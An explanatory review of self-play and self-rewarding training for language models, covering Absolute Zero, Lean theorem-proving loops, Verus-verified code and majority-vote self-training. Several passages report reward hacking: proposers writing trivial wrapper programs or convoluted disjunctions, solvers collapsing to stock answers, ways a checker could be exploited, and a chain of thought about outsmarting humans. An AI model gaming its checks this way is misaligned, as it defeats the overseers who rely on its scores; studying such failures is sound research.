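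The improvement in mathematics is still the most impressive result, because the model had trained only on its own programming tasks. Six models trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. That comparison somewhat overstates Absolute Zero's advantage, because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0. The other two, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter coder as Absolute Zero, gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2.

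A likely reason is that the tasks taught the model habits that are useful elsewhere. On abduction tasks, it tries one input after another, works out what the program would output for each, and corrects itself when the output is wrong. Its answers to these tasks also lengthened the most during training. Gandhi and colleagues found that similar habits of checking and backtracking made a large difference on Countdown.

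The claim to have beaten human-curated data is weaker. The 7-billion-parameter coder scored 50.4 overall, compared with 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Absolute Zero scored 46.8 when it started from the same model. Models trained on mathematics problems also scored higher in mathematics, where the best reached 45.8.

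These benchmarks lie outside the game, but Zhao and colleagues did not report a test against a fresh adversary. Such a test might start with their published checking code. To mark a deduction answer, the code evaluates it as Python in a session where the task's program is already loaded. An answer that called the program instead of predicting its output might therefore pass. Zhao and colleagues report no case of this.

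### How much the contest contributes

The overall gain may not come from the contest between proposer and solver. To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed some of them and retrained the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had scored 39.8 before training.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Proposer prompted but not trained | 45.4 |
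| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

When the proposer was not trained, the system still gained 5.6 of the 7.0 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on varied tasks with a reliable check, and much less from a proposer that learns to find the solver's weaknesses. The shape of the proposer's reward may not matter much either. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested a reward that peaks when half of the attempts succeed, and validation accuracy ended up 2% lower.

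Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the proposer the critical component, because its questions became harder as training went on. The two findings are compatible if having a proposer matters more than training it. The untrained proposer in this experiment was still a capable language model with a detailed prompt and a growing store of examples.

The players also cooperate to some extent. Zhao and colleagues describe the rewards as "mildly adversarial", since one role tends to get less reward when the other gets more, but neither is rewarded for an unsolvable task. The proposer's programs often contained comments explaining the code. When the researchers removed these comments to make the tasks harder, performance dropped significantly. They suggest the comments were hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Some programs also revealed the answer in a variable. Removing those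 variables hurt performance too, so the final system left them in.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, hoping the tasks would get progressively harder. The model often wrote a program that just called an old one and returned its result. This satisfied the instruction without making the task any harder, and they dropped the idea.

Zhao and colleagues also flagged several worrying chains of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, from the Llama-based version. In the published example, the model writes that it will create an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function and that the aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend human oversight of such systems. The proposer's prompt had called for a difficult puzzle to serve as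 an IQ test for a "test subject", so the model may only have been elaborating on its instructions. The example doesn't show that the model pursued this aim outside the puzzle, but it does show that checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unsupervised.

### Whether the training adds new abilities

A common objection to this kind of training is that it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right.

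Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, for an average of 99.7%, while the trained model solves only the first, for an average of 50%. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

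*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which shares several authors with Absolute Zero, found that models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers did better than their base models at small $k$ but worse at large $k$. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, did expand what the models could solve.

Chae and colleagues ran the same test on Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models, using two sets of programming problems and the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained models again solved more problems than the base models at small $k$ and fewer at large $k$, but the difference at large $k$ was not statistically significant. The results therefore show no sign that self-play expanded the range of problems these models could solve, and no clear evidence that it narrowed that range.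 Chae and colleagues did not test the 14-billion-parameter model, which had improved the most. They also found the models' outputs became less varied during training.

Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot escape this limit, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, and the answers it "cannot" produce are those too rare to turn up in training. By the same standard, AlphaGo Zero's training only strengthened moves that its initial random network already had some chance of playing. A model that goes from one success in a million attempts to one in two has, in practice, gained a new ability.

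Several works suggest that training on easier problems can, to a limited extent, make solutions to harder ones common enough to turn up and be rewarded. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. *Ring-Zero* interprets the early rise as the discovery of dormant reasoning patterns from pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports a rough consensus that training sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

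Absolute Zero's reward is designed to keep its tasks at that edge, so the approach is sensible even if Chae and colleagues found no expansion. But the 2026 pass@k results concern reinforcement learning in general, so a pass@k test of a larger Absolute Zero model would be better evidence.

Absolute Zero's limits are clearer when a model must absorb new knowledge through training. *SE-Bench* (2026) tested this, and Absolute Zero scored 0.0. Ordinary fine-tuning on similar problems, also written by the base model, reached 22.5%. *SE-Bench* therefore attributes the failure to reinforcement learning, since the self-made problems were good enough to learn from.

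### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero data" in the title of Zhao and colleagues' paper means that nobody supplied training problems or answers. *SPADE* (2026) likewise groups Absolute Zero with "fully data-free methods". The description is fair in that sense, except for one trivial starting program, which Zhao and colleagues say the model did not need. Human choices still entered the loop in all four of the places where they can.

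In Absolute Zero, humans wrote the two reward rules that decide who wins. One rewards the proposer for problems the solver occasionally fails, and the other rewards the solver for correct answers. Both roles also lose points for badly formatted responses.

The researchers decided what counts as true when they chose Python to check answers. This check is grounded, but it limits training to problems whose answers can be checked by a short program that gives the same result on every run. Models that propose mathematics problems use a proof assistant as the checker.

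The model invents the individual tasks, but people chose the three types of task. The experiments without induction or abduction suggest that this choice added about three points, twice as much as training the proposer did. People also wrote the proposer's prompts, which ask for problems that need many steps of reasoning and suggest computer science techniques such as recursion and dynamic programming.

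The starting model is probably the largest human contribution. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, it had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. The same training added 10.2 points to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder and 3.2 to the slightly larger Llama model. Adding human-written problems made much less difference. When Zhao and colleagues filled the initial store of tasks with exercises from LeetCode, a coding-practice site, programming scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same height, and mathematics scores were lower.

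## Self-play in machine-checked mathematics

Running a program shows what it does with one input. Most theorems make a claim about infinitely many cases, so the Python checks in Absolute Zero cannot settle them. A proof assistant can verify such a theorem by checking a formal proof that covers every case.

### What Lean checks

Lean, the proof assistant used in most of the work below, treats a statement as a type of object and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a function that takes a pair, made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid, checks the type of the object the function returns. If the function returned the pair in its original order, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

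People and language models usually write tactics, which are short commands that build a proof object step by step. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished object however it was built.

This leaves a generator very little to exploit. Lean does have a placeholder, "sorry", that marks a gap in a proof, and anyone can add a new axiom and prove whatever follows from it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards against both in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. The software rejected any step that used the placeholder. Every finished proof then went through a separate run of the standard Lean program, and a further command confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three built-in axioms. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof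 through, but the kernel gives a generator much less to exploit than a trained judge does.

Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it will accept proofs of trivial statements such as 1,000,001 + 1 = 1,000,002. It will also accept a proof that any whole number that is both even and odd equals 7, because no such number exists.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. To train AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the model translated 60% correctly with one attempt at each. The mistranslated statements were still useful for training, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. But for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts wrote the formal statements by hand.

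A loop that invents its own theorems therefore needs some other way to decide which statements are worth proving.

### Choosing what to prove

Poesia, Broman and colleagues came closest to an AlphaGo Zero for mathematics in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Their system, Minimo, started with random weights and the axioms of one subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). They point out that the analogy with Go does not hold at the start, because mathematics has no equivalent of the empty board and its rules do not determine which statement to try next.

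A random network would almost never write a meaningful statement, so at each step Minimo allows only continuations that fit the grammar of the formal language. It then searches for a proof, much as AlphaZero searches for a move. When it finds one, it measures the statement's difficulty by how low a probability the network gave that proof, and it trains the conjecturer (the proposer) to write statements that are hard but still provable. Most searches fail, but a failed search often proves another statement along the way, and Minimo relabels it as a successful proof of that statement.

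Minimo got better at proving theorems in all three subjects. It also improved on human-chosen theorems that were not in its training, taken from a logic textbook and a teaching game about the natural numbers. This is good evidence that a loop can learn some mathematics from axioms alone, although on a small scale, with five rounds of training and a simplified formal language.

Minimo's standard for a good problem is difficulty. An even simpler standard is novelty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that rewarding an agent for reaching new states is enough for learning a maze but not for mathematics, where only some new statements are interesting.

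In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) started from a pretrained language model and used the full Lean language. Their conjecturer sees a theorem with its proof and writes a related statement, which the prover then attempts several times. The conjecturer trains on statements that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. This rule is much like Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) calls the two roles in such loops asymmetric but cooperative.

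Besides difficulty, Dong and Ma considered the length of each conjecture's shortest proof divided by the length of the conjecture, and discarded the lowest 20%. A 300-character statement with a 60-character proof has a ratio of 0.2, so it would probably be discarded. They also gave more weight to conjectures that resembled human-written statements the prover had not yet proved. They warn that the conjecturer could otherwise settle on a single kind of problem.

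The human-written statements came from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000. STP proved 28.5% of them, compared with about 13% for the best earlier system, which another team built, so some of the difference may be due to the starting model. In a fairer comparison, using the proof assistant Isabelle, Dong and Ma continued training the same partly trained model with either STP or ordinary training on the fixed collection. STP improved faster from every starting point they tried.

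At one stage of training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, or about one in 19,000, so the prover had almost nothing to learn from them. By contrast, it could prove at least 47% of the conjectures.

### AlphaProof and its fixed proposer

AlphaProof also creates extra problems, but the model that proposes them never learns. After its main training, AlphaProof can spend days on a single hard theorem. Google's language model Gemini first writes variants of the theorem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. The team guided Gemini with 791 examples, each pairing a problem with a variant. Gemini then writes more variants based on the promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands for each theorem, and AlphaProof trains on them together with the original.

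At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of this training on each.

| Method | Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

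The times are for a single TPU, Google's AI chip, and the Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates. Training on variants added about 15 points to the longest search's score on both sets, but it used a thousand times as much computation. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours, 360 times as long, had added 10.5 and 11.5 points. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would have added roughly 12 and 13 more. Training on variants may therefore be only a few points better than searching longer, although nobody knows whether longer searches would have kept improving the scores.

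Mathematical taste is among the questions Hubert and colleagues leave open. The question largely didn't arise for AlphaProof, because a person had already picked the theorem and the variants only had to help with that theorem.

### Adding a guide

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which shares its last author with STP, examines why self-play with language models tends to stall in long runs. The paper attributes the problem to the conjecturer. If the conjecturer's reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, it eventually learns to write artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. The paper's method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, a guide that scores each invented problem.

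All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that already had extensive training in Lean. The solver and conjecturer then train separately, and the guide stays fixed. The system works towards 3,323 target problems. In each round:

1. The conjecturer looks at each target the solver has not yet solved and writes a simpler, related problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every invented problem, and Lean checks them.
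3. The guide compares each invented problem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems it solved more than half the time. The conjecturer trains on a reward that combines the solver's results with the guide's score.

The conjecturer's reward for a problem is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

As in Absolute Zero, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$ when the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, and zero when every attempt fails. Here it is also zero for the easiest 30% of problems in the round. The guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. Then

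$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

Messiness lowers the conjecturer's reward much more than irrelevance does. If the conjecturer writes a clean lemma with a relevance of 4 and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the guide's score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A clean statement with a relevance of only 1, which the solver proves once in eight attempts, still receives 0.875 × 4 = 3.5. A tangled statement with a complexity of 4 receives nothing, however well its difficulty suits the solver.

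### What 200 rounds achieved

The score in these experiments is the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once during training. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each run to estimate the ceiling it was approaching. The estimated ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, which they describe as 7% higher than for their best reinforcement-learning baseline, a solver that trained on the targets alone. Self-Guided Self-Play passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

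After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, solves in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model made eight attempts at each target per round, or about 1,600 in total, and was training on those same targets throughout. Bailey and colleagues use the larger model only as a reference point, and its results do show that many of the targets are difficult.

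Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved. The baseline's score on this set is zero by definition, and it had made half as many attempts, so a second or longer baseline run might have solved some too.

Lean accepted a proof of every solved target, so reward hacking cannot explain these gains. Bailey and colleagues report no scores on problems outside the 3,323, so their results don't show whether the solver became better at mathematics in general. STP and AlphaProof were tested on separate problems. STP, for example, proved 65.0% of miniF2F, a standard set of school competition problems, with 3,200 attempts at each problem.

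STP led at first on the 3,323 targets, but Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million attempts, so a short experiment would have shown STP ahead.

### Removing the guide

Without the guide, the conjecturer's reward depended only on the solver's results, and after about four million attempts its problems began to degenerate. The share of problems whose conclusion was a disjunction, a chain of claims joined by "or", rose to more than 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times as long as the targets' conclusions.

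The reward encourages such statements. A disjunction is true if any one of its claims is true, so a conjecturer can hide one provable claim among several false ones. The whole statement is then provable, but the solver will often fail to find the right claim. In an example from late in training, both versions of the conjecturer started from the same target. The version with the guide wrote a related problem that assumed an ordering of some side lengths, one of the cases a proof of the target has to cover. The version without the guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

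The unguided conjecturer gave the solver more problems to train on, but the solver proved fewer targets, and the fitted ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%.

This difference of 1.6 points may be no larger than its uncertainty. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The difference here is larger, but both ceilings are estimates. If each has an independent error of about 1.1 points, the difference between them has an error of about 1.6 points. The version with the guide was also ahead at every stage of training, which slightly strengthens the case for a real difference, but the comparison seems to rest on one run of each version.

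There is strong evidence that the problems degenerated, but only weak evidence that this did much harm. The damage might grow in a longer run. A solver may also be able to learn a fair amount from ugly problems, as long as enough of them are related to something it needs to prove.

Human judgement also entered through the guide. Before the main experiments, the researchers did a long test run, read the invented problems and told the guide to mark down the kinds of flaws they found. The final rubric explicitly mentions disjunctions. The low share of disjunctions in the final system therefore shows that the guide enforced a rule its designers had written, but it is little evidence that the guide would catch a kind of bad problem they had not seen. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it to recognise which invented problems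 led to a solved target.

### Removing the targets, or the learning

In another version, the conjecturer had no guide and no access to the targets, only a prompt to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. It learned to write many problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver trained on them solved no more targets than the baseline.

Removing only the guide had lowered performance by 1.6 points, so most of the method's advantage over the baseline seems to come from showing the conjecturer what the solver has failed to prove. Those targets are human-written problems from a public collection of exercises and competition questions, ranging from primary school to university level, which a language model had translated into Lean. The researchers used two earlier provers to remove easy problems and provably false ones, then took a random sample of 5,000 and had GPT-5 mini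 discard those that looked impossible. People had therefore largely decided which mathematics was worth doing before the first round.

The invented problems may act as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets the system solved, the invented problems related to each target became suitable for training more and more often as the system got closer to solving it. This could be because the related problems helped, or because the solver was getting better at everything in that area.

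The researchers also tried freezing the conjecturer, so that it still saw the targets but never learned. This version beat the baseline but did worse than the version without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen conjecturer tended to write, which left it few to learn from.

That may explain why training the proposer added so little in Absolute Zero. A fixed proposer is good enough until the solver catches up with it, and a short run may end before that happens. AlphaProof's fixed proposer could stay useful longer because it generated so many variants and kept building new ones from old ones.

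The solver can also cause a collapse. Bailey and colleagues replaced its training rule with CISPO, a popular method that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The solver soon wrote almost the same proof each time. Eight nearly identical attempts usually all pass or all fail, and the conjecturer gets no reward in either case. Without rewards, the conjecturer stopped improving, and the system did no better than CISPO without any invented problems. Under the main system's rule, which trains only on correct proofs of problems that are hard for the solver, the solver's answers stayed varied.

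### Verified programs and weak specifications

Lean can check any proposed proof of a Lean statement, so a proposer only has to write the statement. For most programming problems, the proposer also has to write tests, and a wrong program can pass them. In an example from *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the task is to recognise prime numbers and the only test is the number 3, so a program that answers yes only to 3 will pass.

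They therefore replaced tests with formal specifications, which state what a program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust, along with any hints the proof needs, and a tool called Verus tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. The proposer is a language model whose weights stay fixed during the loop. Its prompt contains earlier specifications, labelled by how often the solver satisfied them, and an instruction to write a new one of a given difficulty.

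The solver was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table compares the single-attempt success rates of this method (PSV), the same model trained only on the original problems, and AlphaVerus, an earlier system that relies on prompting.

| Training problems | Test | AlphaVerus | Original problems only | PSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | MBPP | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| Dafny2Verus | HumanEval | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% |
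| Same as the test | Dafny2Verus | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| Same as the test | MBPP | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| Same as the test | HumanEval | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |

In the last three rows, the loop started from the test's own specifications, but not their solutions. The "up to 9.6x" improvement in the paper's abstract comes from the fourth row, where the comparison model scored only 3.8%. In the first two rows, which are better evidence of general ability, the method scored 2.3 and 1.5 times as high as training on the original problems alone.

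Verification mattered far more than the other parts. When the solver trained on all its programs, right or wrong, the average over all the tests fell from 43.3% to 27.9%. Removing the difficulty labels lowered it only to 40.9%, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it to 38.7%. Even with the labels, the proposer had only loose control over difficulty, since the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

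Wilf and colleagues call the signal from Verus "sound" and "non-exploitable", but in their appendix they make the narrower claim that it is sound with respect to the specification. The difference matters when a model writes the specifications. One of their examples, a task to find the largest number in a non-empty list, requires that no number in the list is larger than the result and that the result appears in the list. If a proposer omitted the second condition, a program that always returned 2,147,483,647, the largest number the data type allows, would meet the specification for every input. Verus would correctly verify the program, and the solver would train on it.

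The system filters specifications before use, and fewer than half of the distinct ones passed. But the filter puts an empty placeholder where the program would go and has Verus accept it without proof, so it can detect a badly formed specification but not one whose requirements are too weak.

Weak specifications probably did limited damage in these experiments. The tests used specifications from existing, mostly human-written problems, so the gains in the table reflect success at meeting requirements the proposer did not write. The proposer also had no reward to maximise, so nothing pushed it towards odd or empty specifications. A proposer trained on the solver's success rate would be under that pressure even with a sound checker, as was the conjecturer that filled its problems with disjunctions.

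## Loops that reward a model for agreeing with itself

Lean and Python can check an answer only if someone has put the question into a formal language. Most questions are in ordinary language and have no such checker. One workaround is to have a model answer each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct, so the score depends only on the model's own answers.

### How agreement becomes a reward

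Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Twelve answers are the same, and the other four each differ from all the rest. A majority-vote reward scores each of the twelve 1 and each of the other four 0. A smoother version scores each answer by the fraction of the 16 that match it, including itself, so the twelve get 12/16 = 0.75 each and the others get 1/16 each. The average score is about 0.58, so training makes the popular answer, which scores above average, more likely and the others less likely.

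The scores are the same whether the twelve are right or wrong. If they are right, training with an answer key would have pushed the model in the same direction. If they are wrong and one of the other four is right, training suppresses the right answer, because it scores about 0.52 below the average.

The method therefore depends on how often the most common answer is right. If the model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote among 15 attempts is right about 79% of the time. As a checker, the vote has a generation-verification gap of 19 points. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 21% of the time and the gap is −19 points.

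*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training on a question drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model starts with an average accuracy of 50% on ten questions, and its most likely answer is right for eight of them, training would raise its accuracy to 80% and no higher, and the model would never again answer the other two correctly.

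This account treats each question separately, but all the questions train the same weights. As a result, early training goes better than the account predicts, and long training goes much worse.

### Early gains and a sudden collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the majority-vote reward to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 model answers to each. The researchers trained a separate model on each of three collections of problems, without using the answers supplied with them, and tested the models on competition problems from outside those collections.

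At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when the reward came from the true answers. It peaked at roughly double the base model's accuracy with each of the three training collections, and with two of them the peak was as high as in training with true answers.

On the third collection, DAPO, which is harder and contains about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what training with true answers eventually reached, then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. The same thing happened on the easier MATH collection after more than two passes through the problems.

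A model that gives one answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the highest possible reward. It also has much less to learn than a model that solves the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a model trained on majority votes reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer.

The outcome was different when Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems from one competition. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, as the question-by-question account predicts, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the votes on such a small set soon become unanimous, after which the reward no longer changes the model. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, so the reward keeps pushing it toward agreement.

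They also found some ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO. Another was to take the votes from a frozen copy of the base model, so that the model in training could not change its own labels. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also worked for at least three passes, even when the researchers chose those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

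*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several other models under prolonged majority-vote training, and only a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics remained stable. The model that collapsed on DAPO was also a mathematics specialist, so specialisation may only delay collapse.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that training a model on its own majority votes can correct its most common answer to a problem, not just reinforce it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 134 difficult problems it had not trained on. The base model's vote was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 training steps, the vote was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as would change just from drawing new answers.

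Their explanation is that a training step adds up the changes from all 256 problems in a batch and applies the total to one set of weights. In the Qwen3 models they measured, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

The sum of 256 equal-sized errors is only about √256 = 16 times as large as one error when they push in unrelated directions, compared with 256 times when they all push the same way. Wilson and colleagues measured these directions and found that majority-vote errors were about as unrelated to each other as the effects of a random reward. The correct labels shared a direction, so their effects added up.

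They corrupted the true labels in two ways to test whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a right answer earns $1-\varepsilon$ on average and a wrong one earns $\varepsilon$. The difference, $1-2\varepsilon$, is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so training moves in the right direction but more slowly.

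They then flipped the same share of labels by a rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the two point the same way. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

This may also explain the collapse on DAPO. A model that gives a stock answer repeats the same mistake on every problem, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, because they followed their runs for only about 20 steps. Even in that time, training on true answers raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers from 74.7% to 84.5% on 500 held-out problems, while majority-vote training raised it to only 77.2%.

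They also found that fresh votes gave much more of the benefit of true labels than labels from a frozen base model did, although the frozen labels were nearly as accurate. Shafayat and colleagues had found that frozen labels worked about as well as fresh ones. The two teams used different models and measured different things, so it is unclear how much freezing the labels to prevent a collapse reduces learning.

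### R-Zero, where the model also writes the questions

People wrote the problems in all of these experiments, but in *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) the model writes them too. As in Absolute Zero, one role proposes tasks and the other solves them, though without a Python interpreter to supply the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its majority answer becomes the label. The solver then trains on the questions where its answers agree only some of the time.

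After three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained an average of 3.81 points on general reasoning tests, and a smaller model, OctoThinker-3B, had gained 3.65. These tests are outside the loop, so the gains are evidence that the models improved.

However, VentureBeat reports that when the researchers compared the labels with the answers of a much stronger language model, the labels' accuracy had dropped from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. Huang told the outlet that this was a fundamental problem for systems that train themselves.

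The decline follows from the design, because the proposer learns to write questions the solver finds harder, and a vote is less reliable on harder questions. The filter on agreement doesn't solve this, because it favours questions on which the solver is unsure. If the answers split evenly, the question may be usefully difficult, but it may also be ambiguous or have no answer.

Retraining a model on its own votes does not always make the labels less accurate. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds of training on a set of unlabelled problems. The set did not include increasingly hard questions from a proposer, which probably explains an important part of the difference, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

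Chu, Jeon and colleagues later ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base in *J-Zero* (2026). The model's average score on tests with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 49.6 by the second round and then declined. One repair, described in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), is to show the proposer a few human-written examples and mix human-written problems into the solver's training. This loses part of R-Zero's appeal, because people again supply some of the problems.

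### Filtering the tasks or checking the answers

R-Zero lacks two external checks that Absolute Zero has, one on whether a question makes sense and one on whether the answer is correct. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two checks separately. They used Qwen3-4B-Base both to write short Python programs with inputs and to predict the programs' outputs.

Their filter lets a task into training only if its program runs and gives the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero. When the filter is off, every task in a readable format enters training.

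The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often. The researchers measured failure by comparing the solver's answers either with Python's output or with the answer the proposer had claimed. They chose the solver's reward separately, using either a comparison of each answer with Python's output or the smoother agreement score, which gives $k/16$ to an answer shared by $k$ of 16 attempts.

They repeated the experiments in an artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. In this language, ADD(x, MUL(y, y)) with x = 1 and y = 3 gives 10. Every valid expression has exactly one answer, and the model could not have learned the language before the experiment. The base model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the artificial language.

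| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Python or interpreter | correct answers | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Python or interpreter | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | its own claimed answers | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | correct answers | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | its own claimed answers | correct answers | 0.006 | 0.58 |
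| Off | Python or interpreter | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | its own claimed answers | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the filter learned, but accuracy fell almost to zero in every run without it. Within about 200 steps, the unfiltered solvers rewarded for agreement reached nearly perfect agreement but were almost always wrong.

The collapse of the solvers rewarded for correct answers is more surprising. Pu and colleagues explain that, without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output can vary, for example with the order in which Python lists the items in a set. A correct prediction could then score zero, so the reward stopped being informative. This explanation seems incomplete, because an uninformative reward should leave the model roughly where it started, at 0.14, and something must have pushed it down to 0.002.

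In the artificial language, only the solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed. The others stayed near their starting level because the language rules out ambiguous programs. Each score comes from 150 problems, so its standard error is about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are far too large to be chance, but the gains with the filter, from 0.53 to about 0.6, are not much larger than the uncertainty.

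### A 5% leak and a better-informed proposer

Pu and colleagues then made the filter imperfect by admitting a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. They used the agreement reward for the solver and judged the proposer by its own claimed answers.

With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. The training gap therefore revealed the problem at a leak level where test accuracy did not. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but it was 0.004 with a 40% leak. An average over several kinds of coding test was even less sensitive, and was still slightly above its starting value with a 40% leak.

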